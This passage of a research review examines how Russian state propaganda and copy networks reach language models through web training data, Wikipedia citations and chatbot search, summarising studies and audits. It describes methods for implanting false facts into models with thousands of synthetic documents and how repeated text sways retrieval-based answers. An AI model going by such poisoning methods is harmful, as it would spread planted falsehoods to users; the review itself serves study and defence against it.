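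The missing number for state media would be fairly easy to get, because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public and list the address of each page. Anyone could look up the 1,183 state media addresses in both and divide the FineWeb-Edu count by the FineWeb count. Doing the same for a few hundred ordinary newspapers would show whether state outlets do better or worse than the rest of the press.

Until someone does this, the evidence only supports a guess. Large state outlets employ editors and write long articles in standard English, so they probably pass the filter about as often as newspapers covering the same subjects. If so, a newspaper that repeats a claim from RT has no advantage over RT at this stage. Wikipedia has an advantage only because developers add it separately.

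Crude copy sites should score lower, especially those that post short, badly translated items from Telegram. It isn't clear how much lower, because the Pravda network also republishes full RT and TASS articles, and machine translation can now produce fluent English.

In Russian, selecting for good writing could make the training text more one-sided. Bergmanis and colleagues note that since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been a crime in Russia, with sentences of up to 15 years. Professional newsrooms inside the country therefore can't print the opposing view, and a filter that ranks professional writing above forum posts would tend to keep their version of the war. The Tilde team filtered out much of this material by subject, but they have not yet tested how often their model repeats Russian propaganda.

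A developer could instead train a classifier to recognise propaganda. In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders marked whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The best large language model reached an F1 score of 0.73 on the same pages. (F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are flagged correctly with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers trained for the task, which need little enough compute to run on a whole web crawl, reached only about 0.5.

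These findings come from search results, and a web crawl would be harder to filter because propaganda is much rarer there. In the latest crawl of English FineWeb, about 180 pages in every 100,000 come from state-controlled outlets. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of other pages would remove about 1,000 of them to catch those 180. The smaller language models in *SWARM* also tended to mistake pages about a propaganda narrative for pages that supported it, so a filter built on one of them would probably remove many fact-checks too.

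## Whether models learn more from text that looks reliable

The Karsmunde calculation gives every exposure the same weight, whether the claim appears on Wikipedia or on the fake Baltic outlet's site. If models gave more weight to reputable pages, as most human readers do, the indirect route would be stronger than calculated. For example, if an exposure on the outlet's site had half the effect of one on Wikipedia, the network would need 3,000 pages instead of 1,500 to match the single Wikipedia sentence.

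A model could learn to prefer good sources even though nothing in pretraining directly teaches it to, because true statements help it predict other text. If Wikipedia names the mayor of a town, the same name will probably turn up on other pages, while a rumour from an anonymous message board is less likely to.

### Two sources that disagree

*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) tested this idea by training GPT-3 further on descriptions of 60 made-up chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that showed which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the two conflicting versions.

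The model repeated TechNews's version for 98% of the 20 when TechNews had been right every time, and for 92% when it had been right 75% of the time. When both outlets were right equally often, the figure was 60%, which is near chance given the variation between runs. So a large model can learn which of two named sources to follow and apply that to subjects where it has no other evidence.

The Karsmunde case differs in that no source contradicts the story about the wells. The relevant question is therefore whether a model learns an uncontested claim more readily from a source with a good record.

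### The experiment with random tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether models learn more from text that looks reliable, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings (Cleopatra might become "xyz"), and then trained the model in two stages.

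In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living (queen), and on definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings too, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did. For example, a false definition might pair "abc" with Socrates when the answers about abc fit somebody else.

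In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, with new aliases and new people. All of these definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. The researchers then asked questions about the new people. The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag, although the two kinds of definition differed in nothing else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant, and it held up over 20 runs.

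The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the contents of one kind more when answering questions. DFRLab's test, which has a model complete a known article, would therefore miss this effect, because it measures only how well the model can reproduce the text.

In follow-up tests, the effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, so it may be larger in today's leading models. It shrank with larger batches, meaning the model processed more examples before each update to its weights. Commercial pretraining uses very large batches, which could weaken the effect, but the models in this test also got worse at everything else as the batches grew, so the cause of the shrinkage is unclear.

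In another test, the good tag was right only 95% of the time. The model absorbed the false definitions marked with the good tag more than the true definitions marked with the bad tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. This is the best evidence for the thesis in these experiments, since Wikipedia is also right most of the time, and a model could absorb a false sentence there more readily because of the accurate ones around it.

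The gap between the two tags was wider when the model was asked a more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?". But the model answered questions about definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, better than questions about definitions with the reliable tag. This was the most awkward result, and the researchers could not explain it. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead.

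The model may have learned to discount text with the bad tag more than to trust text with the good one. If real models behave the same way, they would do little to discount a new propaganda site, because it has no record yet. They would instead discount outlets with many pages in the training data that other pages contradict.

### What could serve as a tag on the web

All of this used artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say it still needs to be reproduced with the kind of data real models train on. In a web corpus, unlike in their data, most pages carry no consistent tag. Text extraction keeps the article but usually drops its web address, so the training text may not show that a page came from Wikipedia or RT.

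Style could also serve as a sign of reliability. A model trained on millions of encyclopedia entries could learn that flat, impersonal prose tends to agree with other text. But if a publisher or a developer rewrote a story as an encyclopedia entry, the story would get any extra weight that the style brings. A Pravda site that mostly copies TASS would also have TASS's style, and would carry many routine items that other pages confirm.

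### Training with the web address shown

Developers could supply the missing tag by showing the model each page's address. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggested this after experiments with invented biographies. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about one.

They then diluted the useful biographies with junk, so that seven of every eight tokens described people from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of two. With 300 exposures and the token, the loss disappeared. They compare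 the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, and stress that the model does not need to be told which addresses are good.

Here, though, "good" text only means text whose facts are repeated often. The junk biographies were as true as the useful ones, but each appeared much less often, and the model learned to use its capacity for the text with repeated facts. A propaganda network that tells the same stories in many wordings would count as useful by that standard, and labeling its pages might help the model learn those stories. Tagging the junk with its own token also worked, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that this is practical because junk on the web comes from so many sites.

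In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (January 2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton tested the idea on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, adds a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" to the start of each document for the first 90% of training. The model is given this line but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training uses plain text, so that the model also works without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 over ten benchmarks. A standard model scored 55.7 with the same number of tokens and 56.7 with 240 billion. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they also found gains with other datasets and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

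Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), at EPFL in Switzerland, got more mixed results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, varying the information they provided about each page. The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks, with either no worked examples or five in the prompt.

| What the model was shown | No examples | Five examples |
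|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and type of page | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| MeCo, as the EPFL group ran it | 46.2 | 46.7 |

When tested with five examples, the model that saw full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to perform as well as the standard model did after 100 billion. Without examples, it had no clear advantage. The group could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because it used different data and tests.

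Of the labels in the table, the quality score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier comes closest to indicating that a page looks reliable. The score did not help when given as a whole number, but Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that a scale ten times finer sped up training about as much as URLs did. Using both labels together brought no further gain.

### Why faster learning doesn't show trust

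When Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, they concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. Such a code shows that two pages belong together but carries no information about their reputation, so the results above may not mean that a model shown addresses learns to trust Wikipedia. *Beyond URLs* points to another cause, which is that the end of an address often sums up the page. A model that has just seen "karsmunde-water-contamination" can predict the article more easily, whoever wrote it.

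The benchmarks are also the wrong test, because they measure general knowledge and reasoning, and a higher average doesn't show which pages the model learned more from. None of these studies ran the test needed to find out, which is to put one invented claim on pages labelled as Wikipedia and another on pages labelled as a propaganda site, then ask the model about both with no web address in the prompt.

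Tests with web addresses in the prompt do show that a model links addresses to ways of answering. Without examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on a test of common-sense questions. Its score fell to 53.6 when the questions followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and rose to 60.9 when they followed the address of a trivia site. A model trained this way might therefore keep much of what it learned from RT separate and use it mainly when a prompt resembles an RT page. That would help against propaganda on its own site, but a sentence copied to Wikipedia would be labeled with Wikipedia's address.

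Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, with labels giving the rules behind each sequence. They then removed the labels and had the models finish a sequence from its first few symbols. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for models trained with three and five levels of labels. Given ten symbols, the rates were much closer, at 83%, 88% and 74%. Models trained with labels seem to depend on information about the kind of text they are completing, which a very short prompt doesn't provide. Ordinary questions such as "Is the water in Karsmunde safe?" are short too, although real words provide more of that information than five symbols from an artificial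 grammar.

None of these papers names a released large model trained with addresses, and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes conventional pretraining as using only raw text. The largest model in the experiments on real web pages had 8 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well do something similar, since Common Crawl includes the addresses, but they don't publish how they format their training text.

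### Famous names in the text

A source can also look reliable because of the people and institutions it names. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false facts in a model. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated it as true. The team trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 false facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

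To test whether credibility mattered, Slocum and colleagues had the documents rewritten in four ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody recognisable. The model took up the false facts equally well from all three. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, and the model took up the false facts less well on some tests. The researchers say they can't tell what caused the drop, because this change was less precise than swapping names and often made the documents more generic.

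This counts against the idea that reputation boosts learning, but the setting had tens of thousands of documents for each claim. That much repetition may overwhelm any effect of the source, and the source could still matter for a claim that appears five times. The names were also inside the text, and a model could treat them differently from a consistent label on every page.

Another of their results suggests a different advantage for the indirect route. They held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many kinds of document there were. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but a large difference when the model had to use the fact elsewhere, for instance to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. If this holds in pretraining, a claim that appears in a press release, a newspaper and an encyclopedia entry could affect more of a model's answers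 than the same claim in many copies of one article. This would be due to the varied wording, regardless of the sites' reputations.

### Text that repeats a claim in order to deny it

The formula for effective exposures leaves out pages that debunk a claim, but these pages may also reinforce it. A fact-check that reads "Reports that a NATO depot poisoned the wells of Karsmunde are false" still places the town, the depot and the poison close together, and a model trained to predict the next token learns from such associations.

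In a small test of this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags in the tag experiment with plain words, so that some definitions stated that an alias *is* a certain person and others that it *is not*. The trained model did better on the "is" statements when asked directly who the alias was, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. In the main experiment, too, the model partly absorbed definitions that the rest of its training data contradicted, probably because the alias and the name appeared side by side.

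Slocum and colleagues also tried marking their documents as false. This weakened the model's belief only for the most absurd claims, the category that includes gravity following an inverse cube law. The Karsmunde story is at the plausible end of their scale, since nothing else in the training data contradicts it and depots do sometimes leak. If the result carries over, a warning would be least effective against the kind of claim that fits a data void.

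The finding may not carry over fully to fact-checks, because these documents were written to support the claim, with background and consequences that fit it. A good fact-check explains what really happened, so it gives the model a true account to learn along with the false one.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) reports that several open models became more truthful and better at rejecting misinformation, with no loss of general ability, after further training on false claims that were labelled as false and paired with corrections. But this was supervised training, in which the developer decides what the model should learn and the label is always in the same place. A web page that repeats a rumour in its headline and refutes it halfway down gives a much weaker signal.

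Training a model on a true correction may also fix less than it seems to. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. They tested both groups with direct questions and with a card game in which the right move depended on knowing a country's capital. At a dose of 1,000, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than the comparison models' choices did. Training on the truth afterwards restored the correct answers to direct questions but not the decisions that depended on them. A developer who checks a repair only by asking the model about Karsmunde's wells could therefore miss damage elsewhere, such as in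 its travel advice.

### Community Notes in training data

Most of the 153 Community Notes that cite Pravda sites cite them to refute something. On the evidence above, a model trained on such a note could learn a little of the claim the note denies, particularly if the note appears in the training data without the post it corrects. But there are very few of these notes. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically learned a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported it, whereas even the fabricated E! News videos drew only about 25 of the notes.

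Community Notes may not reach most models. X loads its posts with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so an archived page from X probably lacks both the post and the note. Nobody seems to have searched a public training corpus for the notes. X publishes them as files that anyone can download, so a developer could deliberately add them to its training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has the same owner as X, can get them most easily.

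A debunking is more likely to reach other models from a newspaper or a fact-checker's website, where the article loads as ordinary text. Those articles are also longer than notes and usually explain what did happen, which gives a model more to learn from than a denial alone. But many of the outlets with the best records for accuracy now block AI crawlers, so a corpus may contain a claim but not the articles that refute it.

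## How chatbots that search the web choose their sources

A chatbot with web search can read a correction published after its training ended. It can also read the fake Baltic outlet's article, even if every training filter would have excluded it. The answer about Karsmunde's water then depends on which pages the search returns and how the model uses them.

### From question to search results

The chatbot usually starts by turning the question into one or more search queries. The question "Is the water in Karsmunde safe?" may become a search for "Karsmunde water contamination". That is close to the fake outlet's headline, so this step can help an obscure site whose story matches the query. A search for the town's name alone would favor Wikipedia. Developers don't publish how their models write queries, and the audits below report the questions researchers typed, not the searches the chatbots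 ran.

The chatbot then sends the query to a search index. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's Claude uses the Brave search engine and Gemini uses Google's own index. OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google and discloses less about its arrangements. Siskind argues that the pages available to chatbots favour state media, because state media are free to read and open to crawlers, while many Western newspapers have paywalls or block AI companies.

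A trusted intermediary has its biggest advantage in ranking. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, and a huge number of sites link to Wikipedia. Links can help propaganda sites too. ISD warns that a link can raise a Pravda page's position even when the linking article refutes that page, though ISD didn't measure any change in ranking. But a search engine can only rank pages that match the query, so if only three pages on the web mention Karsmunde's wells, the fake outlet will be near the top however poor its reputation.

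Software then cuts the retrieved pages into passages and picks some for the model to read. A common method converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A source's reputation usually doesn't affect the choice, so the software may well pick an article entirely about a town's poisoned wells over a Wikipedia entry on the town that mentions the wells in one sentence.

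### How often Wikipedia comes up

In measurements from 2026, AI search tools linked to Wikipedia more than to almost any other site, though the measurements differ on how much more. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Wikipedia appeared in the ordinary Google results for 81% of queries, in 49% of answers from OpenAI's Search GPT, and in 28% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Search GPT figure ranged from 35% for business to 74% for music.

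*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also ranks Wikipedia first, but with only 3.6% of all citations. The two results are compatible. If every answer had ten links, with at most one to Wikipedia, 3.6% of citations would mean that about 36% of answers linked to it. The rest of that list is mostly health and climate sources, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, so the questions probably weren't typical of what people ask about politics. Siskind found Wikipedia links for 80% of questions about the three international conflicts in FDD's study.

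These numbers support the thesis's claim about ranking, but they don't measure how often the Wikipedia page was wrong. Few English entries link to the Pravda network, so for most questions a high-ranking Wikipedia entry probably keeps propaganda out of the answer by taking a place that a worse site could have had. The harm is limited to entries like Karsmunde's, where the volunteer has already let the claim in.

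A chatbot's sources can also differ from Google's top results. In *Answer Bubbles*, only about a quarter of the 100 sites that Search GPT cited most were also among the top 100 in ordinary Google results. Chatbots also differ in how many sources they cite. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a paper on getting content into AI answers, ChatGPT cited an average of 3.4 to 9.2 sources for demanding questions, depending on the kind of question, and the AI search engine Perplexity cited 13.1 to 17.7. A longer list leaves more room for a low-ranked site. According to the same paper, the most-cited sites aren't necessarily the ones that shape the answers most.

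### When the passages disagree

Suppose the search returns both the Wikipedia sentence about contaminated wells and a notice from the regional water authority that the water is fine. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models settle such conflicts. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of short tables about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

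Their measure compares the model's choice with and without named sources:

> source preference = chance of answer A when both sources have names − chance of answer A when neither does

For example, a model might choose A 50% of the time without sources, and 62% of the time when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. That is a 12-percentage-point preference for the agency.

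In the experiment, all 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The experiment didn't include encyclopedias, so it doesn't show how much weight the models give Wikipedia's name.

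This finding does not necessarily help trusted intermediaries, because the newspapers in the experiment did not exist. Their names came from templates such as "The [town] Herald", filled in with fictional towns. The models could not have known anything about these papers' records, so a name that sounded like a newspaper was enough. The fake Baltic outlet also has such a name. Most models slightly preferred papers from the same place as the subject, which would favour a site posing as Karsmunde's local news. They also favoured papers with a larger stated circulation, which a fake outlet can make up.

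The researchers then showed the models one of the tables twice. When a single social media user was the source of both copies and a government agency was the source of the conflicting table, all 13 models switched to the user's version. On average, repetition moved the preference by 30 points. Attributing the two copies to different users moved it by 34 points, but naming two users above a single copy moved it by only 6. So repeating the text mattered far more than the number of users named as its source. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the preference for government over social media was about 3 points and the effect of repetition was about 33.

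This could help the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on dozens of sites. Search engines usually hide near-identical pages, though, so reworded and translated versions have a better chance of appearing together. Repetition could help the indirect route just as much. If the search returns the outlet's article, an aggregator's summary and the Wikipedia entry, the model reads the claim three times and the water authority's denial once, even though all three pages trace back to one invented story.

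When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition, the effect weakened, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original order. Further training of Gemma 3 4B, combined with a similar instruction, removed up to 79% of repetition's effect. The experiment was artificial. The models chose between two letters without reasoning first, both versions were equally plausible, and everything was in English. A chatbot that reasons before it answers might notice that two of its results are copies. But even when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although they had no good way of knowing which table was right.

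### When the search returns only state media

Li and colleagues used their WorldStateMedia collection to test models when every page they could retrieve came from state media. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries involved. The software fetched the articles closest in meaning to each question and gave them to one of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B or Llama 3.1 8B.

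In one version of the experiment by Li and colleagues, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones, and the answers shifted towards each country's claims. The shift was strongest when the model read a country's English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreigners, instead of its domestic ones. Li and colleagues measured bias by comparing how well the answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory and in the other claimants' languages. With English-language outlets, the relative gap was over 100% for Llama and Command-R. They can't tell whether the English articles are more slanted or whether slanted text influences models more when it is in English.

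The other version pooled articles from all the claimants. This made the answers more consistent across languages but moved them furthest from Wikipedia's position. Across both versions, retrieval from state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 comparisons, left it about the same in six and raised it in two. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised agreement in seven of eight.

Li and colleagues call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality", so the last comparison is circular. A model that has just read Wikipedia will tend to agree with it, and if a propagandist had edited the entry, repeating the edit would count as an improvement. The result is still good evidence that retrieved text can change a model's answer on a political question. It doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary users, whose search engines would rank plenty of other pages above state media. The setting with one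 country's outlets is most realistic for languages such as Uyghur, in which state media publish much of the web's content.

### Five audits with very different numbers

Several groups have tested commercial chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reused five of NewsGuard's questions and added eight of its own. Maristany de las Casas ran a test for ISD, and Siskind ran one for FDD. The newest test is from Demos, a British think tank. Nilsson-Julien (2026) described its results for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

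| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers that repeat the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | Answers that repeat the claim; answers that link to Pravda sites | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Answers that link to Russian state sources | 18% |
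| Siskind, October–November 2025 | 3 | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Answers that link to "state-aligned" media | 57% |
| Nilsson-Julien on Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 50 claims from one sanctioned site, in three languages | Answers that endorse the claim or treat it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |

These percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend, because some measure links to a source and others measure repeated falsehoods, and some of the questions were much harder than others.

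The best-known figure is NewsGuard's 33%. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. Seven of the ten chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The first two criticisms are serious. The third is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's breakdown, which counts debunking separately, but without the classification rules nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted the answers.

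NewsGuard had also got a figure of about one third in June 2024, when it tested chatbots on claims from a different Russian operation, a network of fake American local news sites (Sadeghi 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). The matching figures could mean that chatbots are about equally vulnerable to both networks, or that the figure depends mostly on how NewsGuard writes its questions.

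A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described asking ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions again. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The article describes this evidence as anecdotal. If the improvement is real, NewsGuard's publicity may have contributed, since articles debunking a claim give search engines better sources to return.

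### Data voids and the direct route

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* is the most useful of the five for the thesis because its questions varied in obscurity. Three of the 13 questions concerned famous claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda sites. The other ten questions were narrower, and 34 of the 320 answers to them (about 11%) linked to Pravda sites. Of those 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from five questions that the researchers had matched to very specific Pravda stories about topics such as biological laboratories in Armenia.

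This is roughly what one would expect if authority decides the ranking on well-covered subjects and relevance decides it where there are few sources. The paper also treats the pattern as evidence against LLM grooming, arguing that successful grooming should produce links for all kinds of question. That doesn't follow, because a network that republishes everything will also cover obscure subjects, and those are the only ones where it could expect to outrank other sources. The paper acknowledges that a campaign aimed at data voids can't be ruled out, but suggests that a deliberate one would concentrate on niche subjects.

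Counting links also seems to miss most of the problem. In the audit, 21 answers supported a false claim, but only four of them used a Pravda link to support it. The claims in the other 17 could have come from the model's weights or from a page that had repeated the story, or the model could have made them up. Microsoft's Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda links, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. Some of the 17 claims may have come indirectly, through trusted intermediaries, but the published figures don't show which sources Gemini used.

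A well-covered subject can still contain a data void. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, Claude linked to Pravda, which didn't appear among the first 100 Google results for the same question. Thousands of reporters cover that war, but a network that posts every few seconds has an advantage when someone wants the latest information. However, Claude searches through Brave, so Pravda's absence from the Google results may mostly reflect differences between the two search engines.

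### State outlets do better than their copies

Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in nearly 18% of 300 answers, but only two links to the Pravda network. The state sources included Sputnik, RT and sites tied to Russian intelligence. The scarcity of Pravda links matches the training data, in which open state outlets supply far more text than covert copies do. His questions were broader than NewsGuard's (one asked whether NATO countries are divided over the war), which probably explains part of the difference in results. Links to Russian state sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

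In one example of laundering during retrieval, ChatGPT was asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes and cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website, azerbaycan.com, had reposted in English. The site was obscure, so its reputation can't explain why ChatGPT chose it, but the article matched the question.

FDD's 57% looks much worse, mostly because of how it defines state-aligned outlets. Siskind calls an outlet state-aligned if it repeats a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence, and FDD's regional experts judged each source by hand. This sensibly excludes the BBC but includes Al Jazeera, which was linked for 52% of questions and accounts for a large part of the result. State Media Monitor, the database behind WorldStateMedia, also classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, so FDD's choice isn't eccentric. But readers who regard Al Jazeera's reporting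 on Gaza as ordinary journalism would want a figure that excludes it, which the memo doesn't give.

The list of state-aligned media also has entries that aren't media, such as the Kremlin's website, Chinese embassies and the Chinese constitution. FDD's questions included "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?" and "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?", and a good answer to those ought to link to the Russian or Chinese government. Congress.gov, the second most cited source in the study, didn't count as state-aligned. The summary describes the propaganda as serving the interests of US adversaries, but the list includes outlets from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kuwait and Singapore.

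So the 57% is better read as the share of answers with at least one link to a non-Western government or an outlet under its influence. A more worrying result from the same study is that the Russian news agency TASS and Pravda appeared for 20% of neutral questions on Ukraine, though that is only about four of 20 questions. The list also gives "Pravda" without a web address, so it might mean Ukrainska Pravda, a well-known Ukrainian news site with no connection to the network. FDD has published its data, so somebody could check which site was linked.

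### A site that poses as a charity

The 50 claims in the Demos audit, including one that Ukraine processes the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products, came from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The audit therefore tested neither an intermediary nor an ordinary state outlet.

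According to Nilsson-Julien, 16.6% of answers either endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of a debate, and 52% rejected or debunked it in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Models from all five developers cited the foundation favourably at least once. Carl Miller of Demos blames what he calls technical spoofing, in which Russian operators add many small details to make such pages visible to AI systems. The article doesn't describe these details or how he tested their effect.

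These claims are so strange that hardly anyone except fact-checkers writes about them, which means the audit measured how chatbots behave in data voids. Its results also fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models respond to the kind of source a name suggests, so a site can get some of an intermediary's authority by imitating one.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a since-retired model that OpenAI had offered only to developers through its programming interface. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model that Demos used from its finished product. These objections are fair, but the public versions don't necessarily do better. When FDD repeated its questions through the programming interfaces, it found fewer state-aligned links than in the chat versions. Pravda appeared at roughly a fifth of the chat rate, and links to Turkey's Anadolu Agency on neutral Gaza questions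 fell from 14 to two. Siskind couldn't explain the gap.

### What a visible link does to the reader

Siskind argues that linking to an answer's possible sources can backfire, because people who click to check the answer may land on something more extreme. In her main example, ChatGPT was asked which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control. It answered that more than 50% was, but linked to an Al Jazeera headline saying that 70% of Gaza was a no-go zone and to another page that gave 81%. The three numbers may measure different things, since a no-go zone isn't the same as territory under military control, and the 81% also counted areas under displacement orders.

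None of the five audits tested what readers did with the links or whether the links changed anyone's mind, but they show that chatbots seldom help readers judge a bad source. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 30 answers linked to Pravda sites without using them to support the false claim. About a third of these answers presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Chatbots may not be able to do much better by themselves. When FDD gave Claude a list of the sources in its study and asked which were state-aligned, Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns.

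Still, a visible bad link is useful to other people. These audits could detect Pravda, RT and Prigozhin's foundation because the answers showed their addresses. A search company can then block those addresses, and a wary user who sees an unfamiliar one can decide not to trust it.

Neither the user nor the auditor gets any such warning from a Wikipedia link. The user would have to open the entry and follow the footnote to discover that the sentence about Karsmunde's wells comes from a fake news site. FDD's method records the link as Wikipedia, and ISD's would not count it as a Russian source. All five audits started from known propaganda claims or outlets, and none traced the sources of the cited Wikipedia pages.

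The same problem would arise with deliberate manipulation by companies or states. Hannah Perry of Demos told Euronews that marketers who want to influence chatbots are already editing Wikipedia, posting on forums such as Reddit and Quora, and writing new pages for AI systems to find. She was describing brands, and Miller stressed that Demos isn't accusing marketing firms of working for states.

Researchers could test the indirect route without much difficulty. They could take the Wikipedia sentences in CheckFirst's data that rely on Pravda links, find the false ones, and ask several chatbots about each. They could then compare the answers with those about false Pravda stories that never reached Wikipedia. Nobody seems to have done this, so the audits give a rough rate for the direct route inside data voids but none for the indirect one.

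## Whether the volumes are too small to matter

The indirect route may carry too little text to change what a model learns. In early 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst found Pravda links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, fewer than one in 10,000 of the tens of millions of articles across all languages. Only 133 of the links were on the English edition. If each of those supports one sentence of about 30 tokens, the sentences total about 4,000 tokens. In a training run of six trillion tokens, about the length of Olmo 3's, that is less than one token in a billion.

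Propaganda sites supply far more text than the Wikipedia sentences do. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, and Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb. But controlled outlets from every country together supply only about 0.18% of the English pages in FineWeb's latest crawl. A sceptic can therefore argue that propaganda sites supply too little text to matter, and that the Wikipedia sentences matter even less.

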